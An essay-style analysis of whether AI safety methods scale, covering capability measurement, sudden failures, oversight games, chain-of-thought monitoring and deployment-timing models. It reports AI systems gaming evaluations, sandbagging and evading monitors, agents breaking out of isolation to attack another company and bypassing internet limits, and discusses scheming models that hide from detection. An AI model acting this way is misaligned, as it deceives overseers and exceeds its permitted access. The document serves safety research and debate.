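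|---|---|---|
| Computing time per task | The budget for each request | Users who split one job into many requests |
| Tools | The tools it connects itself | Software that customers build around the model |
| Number of copies | How many it runs at once | How well the copies work together |
| Further training | Whether to start a training run | How much capability the run will add |
| Theft or open release | Its own security, and whether to release the weights | Everything that other people do once they have the weights |

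Computing budgets can grow quickly. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of coding agents reached $2,400 in October 2026, up 62% in a month. At the 90th percentile, it more than doubled to $23,000. Spending is a poor measure of ability, but a test run with a small budget may not show what a model can do when people use it with a much larger one.

METR deliberately leaves the advantage of having many copies out of its time horizons. If a model solves a thousand one-hour mathematics problems, METR counts this as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share the work. That is reasonable for measuring the difficulty of a single task, but an attacker who needs to find one flaw in a huge body of code can divide the search among copies in the same way. If each copy has a 5% chance of success, and the attacker can easily recognise success, the chance that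 at least one of 100 independent copies succeeds is 99.4%. Real copies share blind spots, so the true chance would be lower.

Theft or open release of a model's weights ends the developer's control. Whoever has the weights can train the model further, run more copies of it, and give it more computing time and tools. If the developer later finds that it underestimated a released model's capability, it can't recall the model.

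### AI research that brings the next range sooner

AI systems can also shorten the time before a developer leaves the capability range it planned for. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. In a public report in August, the company had described the speed-up from AI as large but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in a private version of that report, where its central estimate was just below twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true speed-up could plausibly exceed twofold.

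METR staff then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor closer to 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

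The public case depends on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also acknowledged that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR guessed, with great uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

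Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures, estimating in informal polls that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because a speed-up for individual employees is not the same as a speed-up for the company. In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because of problems with a staff survey. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's later conclusions but said of the speed-up that "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

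Because of this uncertainty, a developer that promises to act at a particular number may pass it without being able to tell. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Cotra, who now works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. The index's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to show whether the company is above or below a factor of two.

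The findings also count against Shah's restatement in terms of inputs. METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, so capability on these tasks must have risen more for each increase in computing power than it did before. A developer who had planned for a hundredfold increase in computing power would have reached higher capability within that range than past experience suggested. A developer who had planned by date would also have had less time than expected. Safety methods expected to last 12 months at the old pace would last about nine months at 1.3 times that pace, six at twice and four at three times.

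Anthropic still decides whether to train another model, and METR heard that AI mostly assists the company's researchers rather than contributing fully autonomously. So Anthropic can refuse to train the next model, but it may have to decide earlier than planned. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026, most of them around the time of METR's assessment. A capability measurement that takes weeks can therefore be out of date by the time it is complete.

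### How wide the safety margin has to be

In January 2026 METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, each source of measurement error corresponds to some progress that a developer might have missed.

| Source of error | Possible underestimate | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statistical error | 2 times | 4 months |
| Systematic error in human times | 2.3 times | 5 months |
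| Both of these in the same direction | 4.6 times | 9 months |
| Discarding GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating instead of scoring it as failure | 6.3 times | 11 months |
| Scoring its cheating as success | over 23 times | over 19 months |

Allowing for the first two errors alone, a developer who measured a horizon of 10 hours would need a safety method that works at 46 hours. METR's tasks in mid-2026 could not reliably identify a model at that level, so nobody could have used them to confirm that the method worked there. The longer tasks METR added in November may help. But these margins account only for errors in software-task scores, not for deliberate underperformance, larger computing budgets or cooperating copies.

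Developers can enforce limits on inputs far more reliably than limits on capability. As long as nobody steals the model, they can keep the weights fixed and keep the tools, computing budget and number of copies at the settings they tested. MIRI's proposed treaty restricts training for a similar reason. Fixed settings suit a limited system that its developers use for one purpose and then retire. They protect Shah's approach less, because each new range of capability requires another training run, and developers can only estimate beforehand how capable the new model will be.

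## Whether safety methods fail gradually and visibly

Developers who can't measure a new model's capability precisely might still be able to keep it safe if their safety methods fail gradually and visibly. Suppose a filter misses 1% of one model's harmful outputs, 2% of the next model's and 4% of the one after that. The developers can see the trend and improve or replace the filter in time. But if the filter misses 1% for three models in a row and then 90% for the fourth, or appears to miss only 1% because nobody has noticed the other misses, they would learn of the failure from the harm it did.

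### The first system that could take over

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that the most important failure will come late. Developers have to align an AI while it is too weak to kill everyone or resist changes to its goals, and the alignment must still hold once the AI, or a successor, would succeed if it tried. Developers can't test their methods under those conditions first, because nobody would survive a failed test.

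They compare this to making a colleague called Bob the dictator of a country. People could first try him out as the mock dictator of a small town. But the townspeople could still stop him, so his good behaviour there would be poor evidence of how he would behave with an army. Developers could similarly try to convince a weak AI that it had a real chance to take over. Interpreting the results would depend on an untested theory of how the AI thinks and how its thinking would change as it became a superintelligence.

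*Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* restates the argument with examples from engineering, including Mars Observer, an $813 million space probe. Controllers lost contact with it 330 days after launch, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the flight, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. The leak probably depended on the stresses of launch followed by months in a vacuum, which are hard to reproduce on the ground, and nobody could reach the probe to repair it after launch.

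Carlsmith calls the same problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can't check that an AI would refuse a real opportunity to take over without giving it one. He adds that the problem gets worse as capability rises, because fewer situations remain safe for testing. An AI that is extremely good at manipulation may be dangerous to talk to at any length, and one extremely good at hacking may be dangerous to run on most computers. One success would not guarantee the next, because each new set of dangerous situations is another first try. But it would be evidence that the methods work, and the developers would have a powerful AI to help them with the next step.

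Carlsmith thinks the problem may be soluble. He is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him if given the chance, although the friend has never had the chance, and people landed on the Moon without rehearsing the landing itself. An AI also has to behave well only in the dangerous situations it actually meets. But his confidence in his friend rests on long experience of how people behave. He says that AI developers may be unable to judge whether an AI's behaviour is good, that the AI may be working against their tests, and that developers can't see clearly how it reaches its decisions.

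Shah accepts that safety methods must at some point go from systems that couldn't take over to systems that could. But he considers this leap far smaller than the one from Gemini 3 to superintelligence, as he does in his defence of Google DeepMind's approach. He also expects developers to move in small steps. A company planning to increase computing power 10,000-fold could first try a 100-fold increase, which would add only 1% to the cost, and see whether anything went wrong.

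Small steps help only if something visibly goes wrong. In an exchange with Shah some years ago, Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, asked what a warning of this kind might look like. He could imagine AI systems clever enough to conceal their intentions and systems too simple to have the problem, but not much in between. Shah responded with a hypothetical AI cashier. During training it can influence only the tip, so it learns to value tips 100 times as much as other payments. Once it is released, customers discover that it gives free food to anyone with a sad story. Many feel guilty and leave a large tip, so the cashier keeps doing it. The company loses millions of dollars within days, takes the system down and finds the cause a few months later.

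The cashier example shows how a failure could be large enough to notice and small enough to survive. Such a failure is also easy to detect, because the cashier has no reason to hide what it is doing and the company can count its money. Kokotajlo replied that several months might be too long, and that companies might apply superficial fixes without understanding the problem. Shah was much less optimistic about what would happen if AI's power rose suddenly, and recalled having put the chance of doom in that case at something like 80%.

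Boaz Barak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, has defended gradual methods against the book. In the book's story, an AI becomes dangerous after a 16-hour run on 200,000 processors. Barak doubts that a technique would work one day and fail completely after such a run. He also doubts that a model would acquire secret aims, care only about taking over, identify with later models and wait for one of them to act. He expects any tendency towards covert behaviour to change continuously from one model to the next, and to show up in ordinary use long before superintelligence. He does not predict that developers will succeed, but he thinks that if they fail, they will fail many times and do more harm each time.

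Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, described a case in which the warnings would stop. Suppose all scheming AIs above capability level X can avoid detection, but AIs can't take over until they reach a much higher level, Y. Researchers could then catch and study only schemers below X, though their methods would have to work at Y. The most useful schemers to study would be those just below X, which would also be the hardest of these to catch. If a treatment seemed to stop one from scheming, researchers couldn't tell whether it had worked or had made the AI slightly better at hiding its scheming. Greenblatt considers this case relatively pessimistic but not totally implausible. He thinks researchers will probably be able to study scheming in advance, though they could easily do it badly if AI progress is fast.

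### Sudden changes in simulated agents

One reader replied to Barak that many methods look good under light optimisation and fail under more. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this on AI agents in four simulations: road traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game. They trained the agents on nine flawed proxy objectives and separately measured the true reward, which stood for what the designers wanted. They also varied the size of the agents by two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the simulation.

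In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents grew, and in four of those it fell suddenly. In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted shorter commutes but rewarded the agent for high average speed. Small agents let their cars merge onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger agents stopped their cars on the ramp, so the more numerous cars already on the highway went faster. Average speed rose, but the people in the stopped cars were stuck. Extrapolating from the smaller agents would not have predicted this, because they behaved quite differently.

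The proxy and the true reward were also positively correlated in most cases, including some where agents exploited the proxy. A developer who checked that the two usually agreed would have been wrongly reassured.

The experiment shows that sudden failures can happen, but not how often to expect them, since the researchers chose the nine proxies themselves. Some of the falls in true reward also depend on how the researchers defined it. In the epidemic simulation, larger agents kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low by acting early. Their true reward fell because it included the political damage from imposing restrictions before the public could see a reason for them. In the insulin simulation, larger agents reduced the patient's medical risk but used so much insulin that the treatment cost more overall. A health service might have preferred the larger agents in both cases.

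In real applications such as traffic control, designers may be able to measure the true reward only occasionally or not at all, so Pan and colleagues tested whether they could catch failures without it. Their detectors compared each agent's actions with those of a smaller agent that people had already judged acceptable. Each detector's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen bad agent as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%.

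One detector scored 89% on a traffic task and 45% on the epidemic task. Another scored 88% on the epidemic task and 57% on a different traffic task. Every detector reported scored below 60% on at least one task, so a developer would have had to know which failure to expect to choose the right one. The detectors were early and the samples small, with 10 to 23 agents per task, and later detectors may do better.

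### A failure that follows a formula

Other failures are smooth enough to predict. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied language models optimised against a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They had it compare pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on the results. Then they optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold model's scores.

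The gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from where they started. For best-of-n selection, the gold score R followed

R = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning, which trains the model itself to produce outputs that the proxy scores highly, it followed

R = d(α − β log d).

In both formulas, α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The shares below follow from the formulas and do not depend on the values of α and β.

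| Distance moved, compared with the distance at the peak | Share of the peak gain left, best-of-n | Share of the peak gain left, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 75% | 85% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 times | 75% | 89% |
| Twice | 0% | 61% |

Best-of-n moves the model very slowly, although it looks more fragile in the table. Choosing among 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4, and choosing among 60,000 gives only about 3.2. Reinforcement learning moves the model much faster because d grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. A developer who trained for twice as many steps as it took to reach the peak would lose about 39% of the gain.

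Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and its predictions held when they tested it on up to 60,000. The constants also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so results from small proxies helped predict the peak for larger ones. This is good evidence for Shah's view that developers can see at least some failures coming. Unlike Pan's larger agents, a language model with 6 billion parameters did not overoptimise more than one with 1.2 billion, and both peaked at almost the same distance. However, that comparison involved only two model sizes.

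Developers could make these forecasts only if they could measure the gold score. The proxy's score keeps rising after the gold score starts to fall, so a developer who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement. Today's developers can check for this by paying people to judge a sample of outputs. This check stops working once people can no longer tell good outputs from bad ones, which is when developers would most need a warning.

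*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in newer methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results with about half the error of a quadratic curve, although the study used GPT-4's judgements in place of ground truth. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that earlier work often takes the proxy as given without examining how much optimisation its training data can support. It describes accurate scaling laws as an eventual goal, so developers don't yet have a reliable way to calculate from their data when to stop optimising.

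### Oversight across a capability gap

Engels used the chess-style ratings to estimate how quickly oversight fails as the overseen AI pulls ahead. Pairs of language models played four games, in which one model tried to get away with something and the other tried to stop it, and each model received a separate rating for each role. An overseer with rating G beats an opponent with rating H with probability

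1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

The overseer wins half its games when the ratings are equal, and 24%, 9% and 1% when it is 200, 400 and 800 points behind. Its win rate declines gradually, though partly because a gradual decline is built into the formula.

Skill in a particular game doesn't rise at the same rate as general ability, so the paper separately estimates how skill in each role improves as models get better. It then calculates the chance of successful oversight when the final system is 400 points ahead in general ability. It allows for a chain of overseers, in which each system that passes helps oversee a stronger one.

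| Game | What the overseen AI tries to do | Estimated chance of successful oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Avoid exposure as the hidden killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Persuade a judge of the answer it has been assigned | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a harmful change in a working program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional company | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. But more capable judges did better in that game while more capable debaters did not, which is encouraging for oversight by debate. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. Stronger attackers won more often mainly because more of their backdoors worked, and their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those from weaker models. A single safety margin for all kinds of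 oversight would therefore be too wide for some tasks and too narrow for others.

These figures are extrapolations from simple games. The models deceived because they were instructed to, and a game about escape is very different from a real escape. The calculation also treats each step in the chain as independent, although a compromised overseer might approve a compromised successor.

The researchers always knew who had won, but a company that uses one model to check another's code can't tell when the checker has missed a backdoor, because the code looks the same as clean code. If a newer model's backdoors cut the checker's detection rate from 90% to 10%, the company would see fewer alarms and might well conclude that the newer model was safer. To notice the decline, it would have to plant its own backdoors and count how many the checker found, but these might be easier to find than a capable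 model's.

### Whether errors become more systematic

A system that hides a dangerous aim until it can succeed has to behave consistently for a long time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models' errors have that kind of consistency. They split error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error a model makes on average, such as always choosing the same wrong answer. Variance comes from giving different answers to the same question. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is variance as a share of total error. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science, general knowledge, coding and safety, and generally sampled at least 30 answers per question.

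Errors became less consistent the longer the models reasoned or acted. This was true even between long and short attempts at the same question, which had similar accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every sample when asked about being disconnected. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a procedure that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

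The measure is the proportion of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as total error falls. If a small model has 0.30 of bias and 0.10 of variance, variance accounts for 25% of its error. If a larger model has 0.04 of bias and 0.06 of variance, variance accounts for 60% of its error, but its total error is a quarter of the small model's.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is some evidence against a treacherous turn, because a model that can't behave consistently through a long task would probably struggle to keep up a deception through years of testing. One participant in the argument with Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argued that such a model would have to hide its intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else.

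Inconsistent errors should also be easier to see, since developers can repeat a test and compare the answers. Developers can also reduce these errors by averaging the answers, which divides the variance by the number of answers. But neither method works well for agents acting in the real world, where many actions can't be undone. Small tests also tend to miss rare errors. If a failure happens once in 10,000 attempts, a test with thirty samples has only about a 0.3% chance of revealing it.

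The paper provides less evidence about badly chosen objectives, because its tasks had clear right answers and the researchers believe their objectives were close to what they intended. They worry that when the objective is wrong, bias from that mistake will dominate as the other errors shrink. A very capable model would then reliably do the wrong thing, as Pan's larger traffic agents did. The models in the study are also well behind today's, so the trend may not continue.

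### Monitoring a model's written reasoning

In chain-of-thought monitoring, another AI usually reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The developers of this safeguard said early on that it might not last. It works only while a model needs to write down the important steps and what it writes reflects what it is doing. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* recounts that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and several colleagues co-authored a joint paper in mid-2025 that called the method valuable but "fragile". OpenAI has said that such monitoring helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour.

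When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Astra is hard to monitor* explains that OpenAI's tests measure how much incriminating information a model's written reasoning contains when the model misbehaves. The Stack quotes the finding that monitorability was significantly lower at most lengths of output. Forkast reports that Sol scored 16.1% and Astra 60.9% on a related test of how well a model can control what appears in its reasoning.

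OpenAI also pushed Astra to evade its monitors. The model could underperform on tests undetected, and could sometimes evade the monitors while carrying out certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding messages in innocent-looking text, and inferred that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. But that limit may not be very low, given the estimates of how much Astra can do without written reasoning.

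The evidence is mixed because Astra also seems to be better behaved. OpenAI says it is better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If it really does misbehave less, OpenAI needs the monitor less. But any flags that came from reading the models' reasoning would also fall if the monitor got worse. If each model committed 100 serious violations, and the monitor caught 80 of Sol's but only 40 of Astra's, the number of flags would halve with no change in behaviour. The other alignment tests make it less likely that a worse monitor explains the whole drop, though a model that recognises tests could do better on those too.

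Nobody has clearly established why monitorability fell. Astra reportedly uses looped transformers, which pass information through some of the same layers repeatedly and so do more of the model's reasoning without producing text. Forkast links this design to the less readable reasoning. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) found several safety experts less concerned about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies may copy the design and take it further until nobody can follow a model's reasoning. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard. If the architecture caused the drop in monitorability, it would be an example of a problem raised in the earlier exchange about warning signs, where another participant worried that old safety fixes might not carry over to a new kind of model.

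Shah can reasonably count this case in his favour. Researchers said in advance that the safeguard was fragile, and OpenAI measured the decline before the safeguard had failed completely. OpenAI now says that it needs ways to audit alignment that don't depend on written reasoning. But it could measure the decline because Astra did badly on tests designed to detect it. A model trying to preserve its freedom of action would have a reason to look easy to monitor during those tests, and Astra is already able to underperform without being detected. *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year, monitoring written reasoning very probably won't be able to do the job that developers now give it. If so, developers have some warning, but perhaps not enough time to find a replacement.

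### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. METR reported in August, after a separate investigation, that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages even though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

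The failure was visible, but the victim made it public four days before the developer traced it to its own systems. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test would score them, which is a familiar goal. This is closer to exploiting a flawed proxy than to planning a takeover, but agents that break into another company in pursuit of a score can still do serious damage.

By the time OpenAI released Astra, it had introduced stricter isolation, monitoring of everything its agents did, and an alignment test that a model must pass before internal use. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run.

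Shah and Barak can fairly say that both failures came well before any catastrophe and that people noticed them. The failures also fit Barak's prediction that misbehaviour will appear in real use as well as in the lab, and they count against a simple version of the opposing view, in which AI systems look safe until the day they take over. But Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is about a later system that expects to win, so it allows for any number of early failures by systems that don't expect to.

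Yudkowsky and Soares may fairly say that seeing a failure is different from fixing it. Agents again acted without authorisation within about ten weeks, at a company that had strong reasons to prevent it and knew what to look for. But the recurrence doesn't show that the repairs were useless. If a repair cuts each agent's failure rate by 90% while the company runs ten times as many agents, the number of incidents stays the same. To judge the repairs, outsiders would need to know how often agents tried to exceed their permissions before and after the repairs, and how many attempts the company missed.

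The incidents are not evidence of a long-term hidden plan, but they can't rule one out, because agents that were hiding successfully would not have produced an incident to investigate.

One critic of gradual methods proposed that before developers build more capable models, they should get the failure rate close to zero on every safety task that existing models can do properly. If a method can't stop present models from lying about their work or deleting people's code, the critic sees little reason to expect it to work on much stronger ones. Another participant warned that a company could reduce the measured rate without fixing the cause and then scale up a model whose remaining misbehaviour was harder to detect.

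## What is gained and lost by waiting for a robust design

Developers who doubt they can measure capability, or notice in time that a safety method is failing, could wait until somebody finds a design that is robust to scale. This would take extra time and effort. Shah also suggested in 2019 that an earlier AGI might reduce other risks to human survival, in which case the added safety might not be worth the delay.

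A calculation with invented figures illustrates the trade-off. Suppose each year of waiting carries a chance h of catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. After T years, developers build a robust AGI that still has a chance p of ending in catastrophe. The total risk is then

1 − (1 − h)^T × (1 − p).

The table shows this total when p is 2%.

| Yearly risk from other causes, h | Wait 1 year | Wait 5 years | Wait 20 years |
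|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 3.9% |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 4.4% | 11.3% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 6.8% | 19.8% |
| 3% | 4.9% | 15.8% | 46.7% |

Building a non-robust AGI now lowers the total risk only if the AGI's own risk is below the figure in the table. Suppose the wait would be five years and the non-robust design has a 10% risk. Someone who puts h at 3% should build now, and someone who puts it at 0.5% should wait, even if they agree on everything about AI.

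The calculation assumes that the work succeeds. If there were only an even chance of finding a robust design in five years, and developers otherwise built the non-robust one, the average risk from building would be 6%. With h at 0.5%, the total risk would be 8.3%, not much lower than the 10% risk of building immediately. One critic of pauses expects even less from waiting, because he thinks alignment research would stall without new systems to study.

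The calculation also assumes that a successful AGI ends the other risks. If it doesn't, people who build now still face those risks over the next five years. With h at 3%, a 10% risk now followed by five years of the other risks comes to 22.7%, which is worse than the 15.8% from waiting. A non-robust AGI may also create new risks each time its developers make it more capable.

### When to stop waiting

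Developers don't have to wait for a particular design. They could keep working until another year of delay would add more risk than it removed. Suppose that safety research reduces p at a rate r, and that a successful AGI ends the background risk h. A short extra delay removes risk at the rate rp and adds it at the rate h(1 − p). The two are equal when

p = h/(h + r).

If research reduces p by 10% a year (r is about 0.105), developers should stop waiting when p falls to about 1% if h is 0.1%, 4.5% if h is 0.5%, and 22% if h is 3%.

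Binder (2021) compared the same two kinds of risk in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, though he called any such estimate very speculative. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk. They may die of something else while they wait, so their personal h is higher than humanity's. Binder therefore worried that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the risk to humanity, presumably because people who would otherwise have waited might then take the gamble.

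### Counting ordinary deaths

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out what follows if only the interests of people alive today count. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks an aligned superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence reduced their death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately with a risk x of killing everyone then gives a longer life expectancy than never launching it if

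(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

Most people who want to wait would eventually build, so Bostrom also calculates the best delay. His rule has the same form as the stopping rule above, but it replaces h with the ordinary death rate of 1 in 40 a year minus the small death rate that would remain after building. The table gives results from his formula.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
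|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The recommended delay is longest when progress is moderate, because very slow progress makes waiting pointless and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary. The delay also depends heavily on whose deaths count. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's rule recommends launching after 9.4 years. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival and puts h at 0.5% should wait about 23 years.

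Bostrom argues that people who value distant years less than near ones should generally wait longer, unless they expect life to become much better after the launch. He adds that the old and the ill should prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy. If an anti-ageing treatment were developed without superintelligence, far fewer people would die during the wait, and a delay of decades could become worthwhile.

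His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then pause before deploying it. He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers have the actual system to study. In his model, progress is very rapid for the first weeks or months, fast for the next year or so, back to its earlier pace for several years, and then very slow. The best pause in this model usually lasts between a few months and a few years.

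This advice doesn't depend much on his ethical assumptions. If a month of research improves safety more once AGI exists, people who care about future generations should also prefer to delay then rather than earlier. But the model places all of the AI's own risk at launch, so it treats the system as harmless while researchers study it. A non-robust AGI could cause a catastrophe during the pause, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

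Bostrom also models safety tests in which a system's chance of failing each test equals its true risk. A system with a 10% risk would pass five such tests in a row 59% of the time, and one with a 20% risk would do so 33% of the time. He notes that these tests are better at identifying terrible systems than at distinguishing between moderate risks. They would be even less useful for a model that detected the tests and changed its behaviour.

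### Objections to Bostrom's accounting

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom writes that Bostrom's paper shocked him, because he knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing threats to human survival. He objects that it leaves out future generations, whom he and many others care about. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for a chance to live to 1,000. He thinks nobody should impose such a gamble on others without their consent. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

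Another critic restated the simplest model's gamble as a medical treatment. Suppose the treatment would give 3% of people 1,400 years of life and kill the other 97% immediately. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, so the treatment is worthwhile under the model. The critic expects most people to find this morally repugnant. The model includes only average years of life, not how they are distributed or who agreed to the risk.

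In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader complained that the choice of ethical framework determines the answer, and another that the paper ignores outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Bostrom replied that concern for existing people may be one part of a reasonable ethical view, not the whole of it, and that philosophers can usefully study one part at a time. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. The online version of the paper opens with a note that he had planned to analyse timing from the standpoint of humanity's survival but left that for later work that "might never get done".

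This is a fair defence of the research. It also means that Bostrom's high thresholds shouldn't be used on their own to justify building a non-robust AGI, and he says that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy.

### Rivals who trade safety for speed

Part of h may come from other developers, who can build a dangerous AGI while the first one waits. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which precautions cost speed:

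1. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, between 0 for no precautions and 1 for complete safety.
3. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI.
4. That AI succeeds with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

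Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting another team win, so it gains εse/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

s = μ/(en).

If this is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The table uses the model's formulas with μ = 1, so a team with no skill and no precautions would tie with one that had the greatest skill and took every precaution.

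| Teams | Enmity, e | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

These results are not forecasts, because the model has a single winner and only two outcomes, and its teams know exactly how much risk each shortcut adds, which real developers don't. But the model explains why a developer might build a design it would rather not build. Waiting for a robust design resembles choosing an s close to 1. A team that doesn't know its own capability or its rivals' makes that choice only if skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners, there are few rivals, and a rival's success would be tolerable.

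Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information increases the danger. When every team knows every capability, the leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. This is just enough risk to make the second team give up trying to overtake it. Today's developers know a good deal about each other because they publish benchmark scores. Secrecy would not be an easy remedy because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, it makes it harder for teams to trust each other and reach an agreement.

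### When the most optimistic developer decides

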